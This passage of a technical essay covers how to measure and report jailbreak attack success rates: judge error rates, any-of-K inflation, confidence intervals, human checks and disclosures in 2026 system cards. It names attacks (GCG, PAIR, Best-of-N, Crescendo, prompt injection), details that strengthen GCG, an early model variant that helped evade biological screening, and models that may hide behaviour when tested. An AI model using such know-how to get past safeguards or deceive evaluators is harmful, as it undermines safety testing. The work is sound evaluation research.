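| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more real successes on model A and wrongly counts more failures as successes on model B. Its errors total 20% of answers for each model, but the first kind lowers the measured success rate and the second raises it.

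Such differences occur in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that a rule-based judge and GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges can also err more on some attacks than on others. Strings of gibberish may confuse a model into giving odd, made-up answers, which common judges tend to flag as harmful.

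False positives matter most for a model that is nearly safe. Suppose a model's true rate is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. The measured rate is 5.9%, and about five out of six recorded successes are false. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.5%.

### False successes add up

The effect grows when a tester counts a request as broken if any of K answers is harmful. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of K harmless answers is

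1 − (1 − FPR)^K

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 39.5% for 50 harmless answers and 63% for 100. A model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore have a measured any-of-100 rate of about 63%.

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is 9.5%. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 95% would have a 67% chance of recording at least one success in those 100 tries.

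Missed harms matter much less here. If one answer in ten is harmful and the judge catches only half of those, it still has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one in 100 tries. The most important requirement for a judge of any-of-K rates is therefore a very low FPR. To wrongly flag fewer than 5% of safe requests after 100 tries, the judge needs an FPR below about 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require checking nearly 6,000 harmless answers and finding no false flags.

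The phrase list failed in this way when Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request 100 times to Llama 2 7B. The list counted all 50 requests as broken, about twice as many as the model judge or the researcher who read the answers did. Even if each answer had only a 1 in 20 chance of containing none of the listed phrases, a request sent 100 times would have a 99.4% chance of being counted as broken.

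Real errors are not independent, so the formula can exaggerate the problem. If a judge always misreads the answers to 1% of requests and never misreads any others, the false rate stays at 1% however many answers the tester draws. The tester can't tell from a per-answer error rate whether errors are independent or concentrated in certain requests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects the best of several answers.

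### When people read the flagged answers

The largest human check of jailbreak judges is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues. They used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks were GCG, its REINFORCE version, PAIR, Best-of-N with up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, and repeated sampling of the plain request. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier scored every answer, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5.

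The labels run from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. A label of 3 or higher counts as harmful, which includes partial help with heavy caveats. Labellers rated whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and got 4,272 more from a labelling service, whose workers first had to pass a short quiz. The researchers checked 90 of the service's labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

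The two batches add up to 6,642, the figure in the abstract. Another passage gives 6,442, which is evidently a slip. The paper counts 1,437 answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives these as 78% and 22% respectively. The percentages must be swapped. The paper also reports fewer answers at each higher score, which would be impossible if 78% scored 3 or more.

Human readers judged only about 22% of these answers harmful, although StrongREJECT's classifier had flagged every one. The researchers chose how many answers to label from each attack and model, so 22% is not the classifier's precision across all tests. Still, most of its flags in this large and varied sample were wrong.

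They then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, where guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's sampled answers to plain requests, and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. A different score threshold wouldn't have helped much. For Llama 3.1's answers, the JailJudge model scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

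The researchers' conclusion that judges do little better than a coin flip in adversarial tests holds for the answers they labelled, but those exclude every answer that StrongREJECT's classifier marked as safe, most of which would have been easy to judge. Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers. StrongREJECT marks 900 plain refusals as safe and flags the other 100 as harmful, but only 50 of those are harmful. A second judge that gives the same verdicts is right on 50% of the flagged answers and 95% of all answers.

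Despite its 95% accuracy, the second judge reports an ASR of 10%, twice the true 5%. The ASR depends on how the judge labels the difficult answers, so high accuracy on easy refusals can hide large errors in it.

Gao's results on a less selective sample fit this explanation. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 90% of 596 answers from HarmBench's own validation set, which includes clear successes and clear failures. The classifier's developers also had this kind of answer in mind, so the newer models and attacks in Schwinn and colleagues' study may explain part of the gap too.

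Nobody labelled the harmful answers that StrongREJECT's classifier missed, so the data can show how many flagged successes were false, but not how many real successes the classifier overlooked.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. The judges evidently share weaknesses, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

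Schwinn and colleagues also offer a reduced test set, ReliableBench, with the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these was 70%, against 57% on all 100 (53% according to a figure caption). They chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure this accuracy, so the gain is probably smaller on new answers. A set of easily judged requests leaves out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda, so a low ASR on it would be weak evidence that a model resists requests for those.

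### Correcting for false successes

To correct an ASR, Schwinn and colleagues multiply it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

If an attack's reported ASR is 80% and the judge's precision is 40%, the corrected ASR is 32%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of any attack and the lowest corrected ASR. This is expected of an attack that draws thousands of answers and stops when the judge flags one.

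For an any-of-K rate, however, the correction can go too far, because it treats each broken request as if it had only one flagged answer. If a request has ten flagged answers, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged answers per request. In practice, the chances won't be fully independent, because a model often repeats the same evasive answer and the judge repeats the same mistake. But the right figure for Best-of-N with all its flagged answers may still be well above the corrected one.

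Other attacks still outperform earlier ones when people judge the results. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) used human evaluation and found that automatic judges had overestimated success rates by up to 213%, reporting up to about 3.1 times the true rate. The paper's new attack still did considerably better than the strongest earlier one.

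Precision also changes with the true success rate. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 90% if half of the answers are harmful, but only 32% if 5% are. A tester who measures precision on a strong attack and uses it to correct the results of a weak one will therefore overestimate the weak attack's success rate.

The correction also doesn't account for harmful answers the judge misses. In the error formula, reported ASR × precision equals TPR × α, which is below the true rate α whenever the judge misses any. Gao's data, in which people considered about 45% of the 596 answers harmful, show how large this effect can be. The last two columns of the table follow from the precision and TPR that Gao reports for four judges.

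| Judge | Precision | TPR | Share flagged | Share flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which rarely misses harm. For the other three judges, small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction, it lowers rates that were already too low. Gao didn't tune the instruction, so better wording might have helped them. But a tester who checked only precision would have picked Qwen2.5-7B as the best of the four judges, although it missed more than four out of five harmful answers.

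### Using both error rates

An estimator that epidemiologists have used since 1978 corrects for both kinds of error. Solving the error formula for α gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two models in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal the true rate of 50%.

Estimating the TPR and FPR requires human labels, so a tester may want to estimate them once and reuse them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of doing this. In the example, applying model A's error rates to model B gives a corrected success rate of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The two models are equally safe, but this "correction" widens the gap between them from 14 points to 23.

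The correction also becomes unstable if the judge is poor, because it divides any error in the measured rate by TPR − FPR. A three-point error grows to five points when that difference is 0.6 and to 30 points when it is 0.1.

Fiedler found both problems in real data, in a test where judges marked two models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. In biology, one judge had a TPR − FPR of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Sharing the error rates between models in this subject produced a confident estimate that ranked the two models in the wrong order. The arithmetic is the same for judges that assess harm. If a judge's TPR − FPR is close to zero, Fiedler advises treating all estimates with more caution instead of looking for a cleverer correction.

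The human labels contain mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's TPR and FPR then measure agreement with the labeller, not with the truth, and that the labeller's errors carry over into the corrected rate.

### Labelling judged failures as well

To find harmful answers that the judge missed, people have to read some of the answers it didn't flag. This needn't take many labels. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 answers, and a person reads 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. If 70 of the flagged answers they read and three of the unflagged ones are harmful, the estimated number of harmful answers is 200 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.03 = 164. The ASR is then 16.4%, compared with 20% using the judge's labels alone and 14% after correcting only for precision.

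*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, included a similar check. A human annotator labelled 250 answers from across the range of judge scores, with extra ones close to the threshold, where a small disagreement changes the verdict. The annotator and the judge agreed on 80% of the answers. After the researchers weighted each score range by its real share of the answers, the success rates in the four experimental conditions changed by +7.2, +1.6, −3.4 and +3.4 points, and none of the paper's main comparisons reversed. A judge can therefore be accurate enough for comparisons like these even if it disagrees with a human on a fifth of a deliberately difficult sample.

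For *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tested attacks on AI agents, researchers checked equal numbers of judged successes and failures. They agreed with one judge on 94% of cases and with the other on 98%, and every error was a failure judged to be a success. The judges' task was easier than deciding whether a page of text amounts to useful help, because they could look for a specific effect in the record of the agent's actions.

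The judges did far better in both of these checks than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. These results don't refute that paper's findings, because the judges, attacks and definitions of success all differ. But the gap shows that a judge's reliability in one test is poor evidence of its reliability in another.

### Asking the judge again

A judge that samples its verdicts can also contradict itself, so the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points when Monteuuis and colleagues required ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one. Their attacks were Best-of-N, PAIR, an attack that explores a tree of rewritten requests, and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. The judges were the two smallest versions of Llama Guard 3, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80% but remained the highest. With ten verdicts required, Crescendo's ASR was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at temperature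 zero, where the extra verdicts changed nothing.

Monteuuis and colleagues interpret the fall as the removal of chance successes, but the criterion removes real ones too. If a judge flags a harmful answer 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time, whereas a majority of nine verdicts would flag it 99.9% of the time. Repetition also can't correct a consistent mistake. A judge at temperature zero that wrongly flags an answer will flag it every time, so an unchanged ASR shows only that the judge was consistent.

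The paper does not clearly distinguish between judging the same answer again and generating a new one. It describes both, but the results suggest that it judged the same answer again. If the model had generated a new answer each time at a temperature above zero, some of the new answers would probably have been refusals, and the ASR should have fallen with k even if the judge always gave the same verdict on the same answer.

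The test sets were also tiny. The main text mentions ten prompts, so one changed result moves the rate by ten points. With five runs per prompt, an ASR of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, even if all 50 runs were independent. The intervals in the appendix are based on 1,000 prompts, although the prompts came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests.

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that accept speech, found its judge much more consistent. GPT-4o judged 1,080 answers three times each at a temperature of 0.5, and its verdicts differed on only nine, or 0.83%. Requiring all three verdicts to be "harmful" could therefore have lowered the ASR by less than one percentage point.

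GPT-4o is much larger than either Llama Guard, and it wrote out an analysis before each score, which may have made it steadier. The choice of answers probably matters too. Peng and colleagues drew theirs at random, while the attacks that Monteuuis and colleagues tested keep searching until the judge flags something. Suppose a judge flags a borderline answer as harmful 30% of the time. An attack that produces ten such answers has a 97% chance of getting at least one flagged, but the judge will flag that answer again only 30% of the time. A judge that looks consistent on random answers can therefore look inconsistent on the successes a search picks out.

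Peng and colleagues also had people label 180 answers, chosen to include judged successes and failures for each attack and model. They found three false successes and no other errors, and report a false-positive rate of 1.7%, which is three divided by all 180 answers. The denominator should include only the harmless answers. If about half were harmless, the rate would be roughly 3%.

The false positive rate (FPR) must be far lower on ordinary refusals. Best-of-N made 600 versions of each request, and its ASR on GPT-4o's audio model was 65.4%. If any flagged version counted as a success and the errors were independent, an FPR of 3% would have raised the ASR to almost 100%. Under the same assumptions, the FPR could have been no more than about 0.18%, even if every recorded success had been false.

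### Every try or any try

When a model answers each attack prompt k times, the success rate depends on whether all k answers must be harmful (the every-try rate) or at least one (the any-of-k rate), even with a perfect judge. If each answer is harmful with probability p, all k are harmful with probability p^k. The table compares the two rates for a made-up test set in which p is 100% for a fifth of the requests, 50% for three tenths, and 1% for the remaining half.

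| Answers per request | Every answer harmful | At least one harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 54.8% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 81.7% |

As the number of answers grows, the first rate approaches the share of requests on which the attack always succeeds, and the second approaches the share on which it can succeed at all.

The every-try rate matters to someone who wants to reuse a prompt without checking the answers, or to a researcher who needs jailbreaks that others can reproduce. Monteuuis and colleagues began with the problem of reproducibility after finding that published jailbreaks often failed when they tried them again.

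The any-of-k rate is the relevant measure of a model's exposure, because an attacker who gets dangerous instructions on the tenth try has them despite the nine earlier refusals. A developer who reported only the every-try rate could call a model 80% safe when a patient attacker can get harmful answers to 80% of the requests. Monteuuis and colleagues' statement that published ASRs are systematically inflated is therefore fair only if readers take those rates as a measure of how reliably an attack works.

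The two rates also need different judges. If a judge catches 95% of harmful answers, an attack that works every time will appear to succeed ten times in a row on only 60% of requests, so the every-try rate needs a judge with a very high TPR. The any-try rate needs a very low FPR, but people can do much of the checking because they need to read only the flagged answers and can stop at the first real success on each request. If the readers are right, every broken request they confirm is real, and the remaining error comes from harmful answers that the judge never flagged.

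## What to report with an attack success rate

Two testers can use the same attack, model, requests and judge and get different attack success rates (ASRs) because their software differs in small details. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (March 2025), Beyer and colleagues varied these details while running GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 100 HarmBench requests. They generated a greedy answer after every step of the search and counted a request as broken if any of these answers was harmful, so the attack had up to 250 chances per request.

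| Set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template with a system prompt, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Looser token filter from a public GCG program | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the added text | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

A chat template is the text that software puts around each message to show whose turn it is. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The model learned to answer and refuse with a particular template and system prompt, so changing either one changes the probabilities that GCG optimizes. Leaving out the system prompt made this model look much safer. Whether to include one depends on the model; Meta, for example, recommends running Llama 2 without a system prompt.

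The token filter matters because GCG picks tokens, while a user types text, which the software then splits into tokens. Some token sequences can never come from typed text. For example, if GCG puts a token for "break" next to one for "fast", and the vocabulary has a single token for "breakfast", typing the word will produce that single token instead. The public program checks the added text on its own, so it misses such merges where that text meets the rest of the prompt. It can therefore count successes that no user could reproduce, though this made little difference in this test.

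Rounding a model's weights saves memory but slightly changes the model. With the same chat template and filter, it lowered the attack success rate by six points. Beyer and colleagues report a drop of 14%, but they compare 71% with the 85% from the other chat template.

A six-point difference on 100 requests could easily be due to chance, and GCG's search makes random choices, so repeating the same set-up might not give 77% again. Only the effect of the system prompt is clearly too large to be chance. The experiment still supports its main point, because a reader who finds 71% in one paper and 85% in another can't tell whether the difference comes from the attack, the set-up or chance.

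In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, leaving a whitespace token out of the target opening weakened the attack. The model begins every answer with this token, but the standard software doesn't add it to the target. If the tester forgets to insert it, GCG optimizes for "Sure" as the first token, where the model almost always puts the whitespace. Much of the search then goes toward suppressing a token that has nothing to do with refusal. After 250 steps, the ASR was 91% with the whitespace token and 63% without it. The printed answers look normal either way, so Beyer and colleagues advise testers to compare the target with the model's real output token by token.

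They also compared two judges on 5.27 million answers from 25 models and ten attacks. HarmBench's classifier gave higher ASRs than StrongREJECT's, by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The gap varied widely even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

### The interval around a rate

An attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests has an ASR of 50%, with a standard error of

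√(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) = 0.041

If an attack succeeds on 50% of 150 requests, the 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 41.7% to 58.3%. A second attack that scores 56% on another 150 requests may therefore be no better.

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many requests, and a margin of three percentage points either side of 50% takes more than 1,000. Most public sets of harmful requests have 100 to 500, and Beyer and colleagues list papers that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159. They also point out that when a researcher saves computation by choosing a private subset, others must rerun every earlier attack on that subset to make a fair comparison. They welcome larger sets such as AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons.

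Such a confidence interval accounts only for chance in which requests are in the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Nobody draws harmful requests that way, so the interval gives only a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Judge errors can also shift the whole interval without widening it.

### Fifty answers to each of 100 requests

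Drawing 50 answers to each of 100 requests gives 5,000 answers but not 5,000 independent observations. If a model always refuses a certain request, every refusal after the first adds nothing new.

Miller splits the variance of the average into two parts. With n requests and K answers to each, it is

(V + W / K) / n

where V measures how much the success probability differs between requests, and W is the average variance of a single answer around its own request's probability. More answers shrink only W / K. More requests shrink everything.

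If 20 requests in a set of 100 each have an 80% chance of a harmful answer and the other 80 each have a 5% chance, the one-try rate is 20%. The variance between requests, V, is 0.09, and the average variance within a request, W, is 0.07.

| Calculation | 95% margin around 20% |
|---|---|
| One answer to each of the 100 requests | ±7.8 points |
| 50 answers to each, calculated correctly | ±5.9 points |
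| 50 answers to each, treated as 5,000 independent answers | ±1.1 points |

The naive margin is more than five times too narrow. The 5,000 answers estimate the average over requests of this kind about as precisely as single answers to 175 different requests would. If the claim is only about these 100 requests, V drops out and the margin is ±0.7 points. Measuring the any-of-K rate and finding rare harm still require the extra answers.

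To get a correct interval without a formula, a tester can resample whole requests:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 50 answers with each request drawn.
3. Calculate the one-try rate, the any-of-50 rate, or whatever else the report gives.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

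This works for the entire curve of ASR against K. It fails if there were no successes, because every resample then gives 0%. In that case, the tester should report an upper bound on the ASR instead.

Near-duplicate requests need the same treatment. If a set has two dozen requests about bombs, the tester should draw or leave out the whole group together. Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations from a table of per-item results.

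Large record counts can mislead in the same way. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences on six models and collected 13,800 records, all from the same 100 jailbreak prompts. For a claim about new prompts, the sample size is much closer to 100 than to 13,800.

A temperature of zero doesn't solve the problem. Miller gives the example of a yes-or-no test in which the probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of 1, the variance per question is 1/4 with one answer and falls towards 1/12 as the tester draws more. At a temperature of zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the variance stays at 1/4 however many answers the tester draws.

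### Two models on the same requests

Most readers want to know whether one model is safer than another. If both models were tested on the same requests, the tester should compare them request by request, since requests that are hard to jailbreak on one are often hard on the other.

For example, an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests against model A and on 30 of the same 100 against model B. Treating these as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of −3 to 23 points, so B might not be safer. But if the attack succeeded on 28 requests against both models, 12 against A only and two against B only, the comparison depends on the 14 requests where the models differ, and 12 of those favour B. The paired interval is 3 to 17 points, which supports the conclusion that B is safer against this attack, but the tester can compute it only if they kept the result for each request.

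*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging over repeated answers together let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than before. Its data come from tests of ability, such as programming problems, so the gain may differ for jailbreaks.

With too little data, a reported difference between models may be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues checked OpenAI's 2024 claim that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than competing models. They compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on public test sets, reading the results off a chart by counting pixels. On harmful requests, o1 gave 274 safe answers out of 313 and Claude gave 247, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). On requests that only sound harmful, o1 answered 232 of 250 and Claude answered 222, a difference that could be due to chance (p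 = 0.12).

When people judged the answers to the harmful requests, they rated 92% of o1's and 90% of Claude's as safe, a difference that could be chance too (p = 0.38). The automatic judge had underrated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than five. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's overall finding stands because it also rests on larger internal tests. They treated the two models' results as separate samples, so a paired test might have found a difference that theirs missed.

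### The average and the worst case

When a model answers the same prompt several times, the average score can hide a rare harmful answer, while the highest score alone doesn't show how rare that answer is. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report both in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and drew ten answers from each of 20 open models to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. A judge with StrongREJECT's instructions scored every answer from 0 to 1. For each prompt and model, they recorded the mean of the ten scores, which they call jailbreak strength, and the highest score, which they call jailbreak success.

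A prompt that scores 0.8 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.08 and a success of 0.8. A prompt that scores 0.8 every time has the same success but ten times the strength. This difference matters when the prompts are used on other models. Angell and colleagues used a prompt's strength on one model to predict its success on another, and the predictions tended to be better when the two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways.

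The highest score, like an any-of-K rate, should be reported with the number of answers and the judge's false-positive rate. The mean score doesn't systematically change with the number of answers.

The same choice arises when an attack has many versions. Maple and colleagues tried 36 versions of their secret-code attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The average version broke 2.7% of requests, the best broke 17%, and at least one version broke 43%. They propose summarising the gap between the best and the average as

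(best − average) / best

which is 0.84 here. The result depends on which versions the tester includes. Adding 36 useless versions would halve the average and raise the measure to 0.92, although the attack would be no different. The three rates themselves tell a reader more, together with a list of the versions.

### A complete report

Nguyen and colleagues end their October 2026 paper by listing the minimum information others would need to check and repeat a jailbreak test. The table below follows their list and adds target openings, forced openings and harmless requests. All entries, including the model, are invented. Brackets give 95% intervals from resampling whole requests.

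| What to report | Invented example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has the weights, and no filters run | The rates apply to people who run the model themselves, not to users of a filtered service |
| Requests | 200 distinct requests that clearly violate a published policy | A harmful answer is a real violation, and the sample size is 200 |
| Software | Exact model version, 16-bit weights, the developer's template and system prompt | Another tester can rebuild the set-up |
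| Targets tried | One-try rates on 50 other requests: standard opening 3%, model-specific opening 6%, judged answers 5%. The main test uses the model-specific opening | The model doesn't merely avoid "Sure, here is" |
| Decoding | Temperature 1, the developer's default | The rates reflect ordinary use |
| Budget | One search of 250 steps per request, about 30 minutes on one graphics processor | A longer search might do better |
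| Tries and stopping rule | 50 answers to each final prompt, with no early stopping | The same answers give the rate for any K up to 50 |
| Answer length | The judge reads whole answers; 12 of 10,000 reached the limit of 2,048 tokens | Late refusals and late harm rarely escape the judge |
| Judge | It flagged 720 answers, and people confirmed 575. People also read 500 unflagged answers and found two harmful | The counted successes are real, but the judge probably missed a few dozen others |
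| ASR against K | 1 try: 6% (4–8%). 10 tries: 22% (17–27%). 50 tries: 36% (29–43%) | Persistent attackers break six times as many requests, and the curve is still rising |
| Plain requests | 50 tries without the attack: 3% (1–6%) | Repetition alone explains little of the 36% |
| Forced openings | After 5, 20 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer: 12%, 18% and 35% | The model recovers less often from longer openings |
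| Repeated runs | Three complete tests, 50 tries: 34%, 36% and 39% | Chance in the search moves the result by a few points |
| Harmless requests | The model refuses 9% of 250; the previous version refused 4% | Some of any gain in safety may come from refusing too much |

The rest of the table shows that someone who has the weights and tries 50 times can get harmful answers to more than a third of the requests. A press release could leave this out and still truthfully say that the model resists 94% of attacks.

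The tester should also publish a file with one row per request, giving the number of answers and how many were harmful. If c of a request's n answers were harmful, the chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one harmful answer is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n. With one harmful answer in 50, the chance is 20% for ten tries. Readers can use the file to work out the curve, the intervals and paired comparisons with other models, and it contains no attack prompts.

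Each of the three complete runs searches for a new prompt for each request, and all the answers to that request within a run share the prompt. Comparing the runs can therefore show how results vary between searches, which comparing the 50 answers can't. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating several answers from one run as repetitions of the whole test. They didn't repeat their own experiment, and they don't claim that its differences are statistically significant.

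Several targets are necessary because models differ greatly in how readily they use the standard opening, even for harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues asked 25 models to write a blog post about a software library and measured the loss for an answer beginning with "Sure". Several models with extra safety training had extremely high losses, probably because their training had discouraged such openings.

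The threat model determines how much a low rate proves. Pratap and colleagues describe an attacker who can only send queries, doesn't know which defence is in place, and uses public jailbreaks. A defence that stops this attacker may still fail against someone who studies the defence first.

The tester also has to say which safeguards were on. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its November 2026 release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant without the separate biological classifiers that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Variants with full production safeguards refused all of them, so a test of the production system alone would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the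 classifiers.

### What developers and outside testers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers much of this list. It describes two jailbreak tests, both run with the production safeguards off. For one, it reports the share of a fixed set of attack prompts that the model refused, with 95% intervals. Half of those prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data, which helps show whether the model's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

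The other test uses attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. It reports results for a growing number of tries and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help on every try. For n tries, the model's success rate is 100% minus the any-of-n rate, so the chart is an inverted curve of ASR against K. The card also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests. Its account of the jailbreak tests doesn't give the sampling settings or the grader's error rates.

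OpenAI made the fixed prompts by having attacker models try to jailbreak earlier GPT models. This makes the prompts a poor basis for comparing the new model with the old ones, and OpenAI warns in the card that the older models' low scores are to be expected. If two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are independent, then on prompts chosen because they jailbroke the old model, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%.

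OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts were designed to beat earlier models, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose them. The test with attackers that adapt to each model's answers gives a fairer comparison, and Astra improved on that test too.

The card also mixes average and worst-case results. For prompt injection, where outside content such as a web page carries hidden instructions, it reports that the defender succeeds on 99.79% of queries on average. If failures were independent and equally likely on every query, an attacker who made 1,000 queries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

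A single ASR would have hidden two trade-offs in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. The card reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to forced openings and harmful system prompts. On cyber-related tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably but also refuses more harmless ones.

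Even a report that states the number of attempts can become ambiguous when others summarise it. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites a success rate of 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario, from an adaptive prompt-injection test in the system card for Claude Fable 5. The summary doesn't specify whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. The first reading would make the model far less robust, because 200 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios.

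Developers and researchers also disagree about what counts as a success. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined examples from a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. Those remaining outputs could count as successes if any answer without a refusal qualifies, but not if a success must provide meaningful help beyond public sources. If both sides had agreed on a definition beforehand, they could have focused on the evidence.

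Outside evaluators can test competing models the same way, which developers rarely do in their own reports. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) combined widely used safety benchmarks with established jailbreak attacks, and tested safety in 18 languages. Readers can therefore compare Gemini 3 Pro with other models without relying on Google's choice of tests. But established attacks aren't tailored to each model, so a low ASR may only mean that the developer has already trained the model against them.

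### Reasons to report less

Limited computing power is a good reason to run smaller tests. Beyer and colleagues concede that attacks already take a lot of computation, and that demanding larger test sets would shut out researchers with little computing power. A small set is also enough when the effect is large. For example, the rise from 8% to 90% on R2D2 is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 requests.

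Saving effort and computation is a much weaker reason for leaving items out of the report. Stating the temperature, the number of tries, the stopping rule and the software versions takes almost no effort. Resampling takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Once GCG has found a prompt, sampling 50 answers to it adds little computation. Human labels and complete repeated runs take far more work or computation. Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a very inaccurate judge, but not to establish the very low false-positive rate that an any-of-K test needs.

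They also consider the more basic objection that language may be too ambiguous for any objective measure of harm, and that research advances anyway. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly while researchers relied on flawed measures of quality. This is a fair defence of using rough tests to explore ideas. It is less convincing when a company uses an ASR to decide whether a model is safe to release, because the decision then depends on that number being right.

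Beyer and colleagues also raise the counterargument that capable models may recognise a test and hide what they would otherwise do. In that case even a complete report could give an ASR that is too low, and more answers or better intervals wouldn't help. They mention studying models' internal workings as an alternative to judging outputs. But in ordinary misuse an attacker gets the outputs, so testers still have to measure them.

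Misuse is a stronger reason for withholding some details. A working attack prompt or a harmful answer can help an attacker directly, and a list of the most effective openings could help someone attack an open model. Publishing all the test requests also lets developers train on them, which inflates later results. Testers can share this material only with trusted auditors and publish the row-per-request file with a number in place of each request.

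The timing of publication can also help. SecureBio reported the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI privately, tested the updated variant, and published its summary two weeks after the release. Readers learned about the weakness without getting a way to exploit it. The number of tries, the intervals and the judge's error rates would give an attacker almost no help, whenever they were published.
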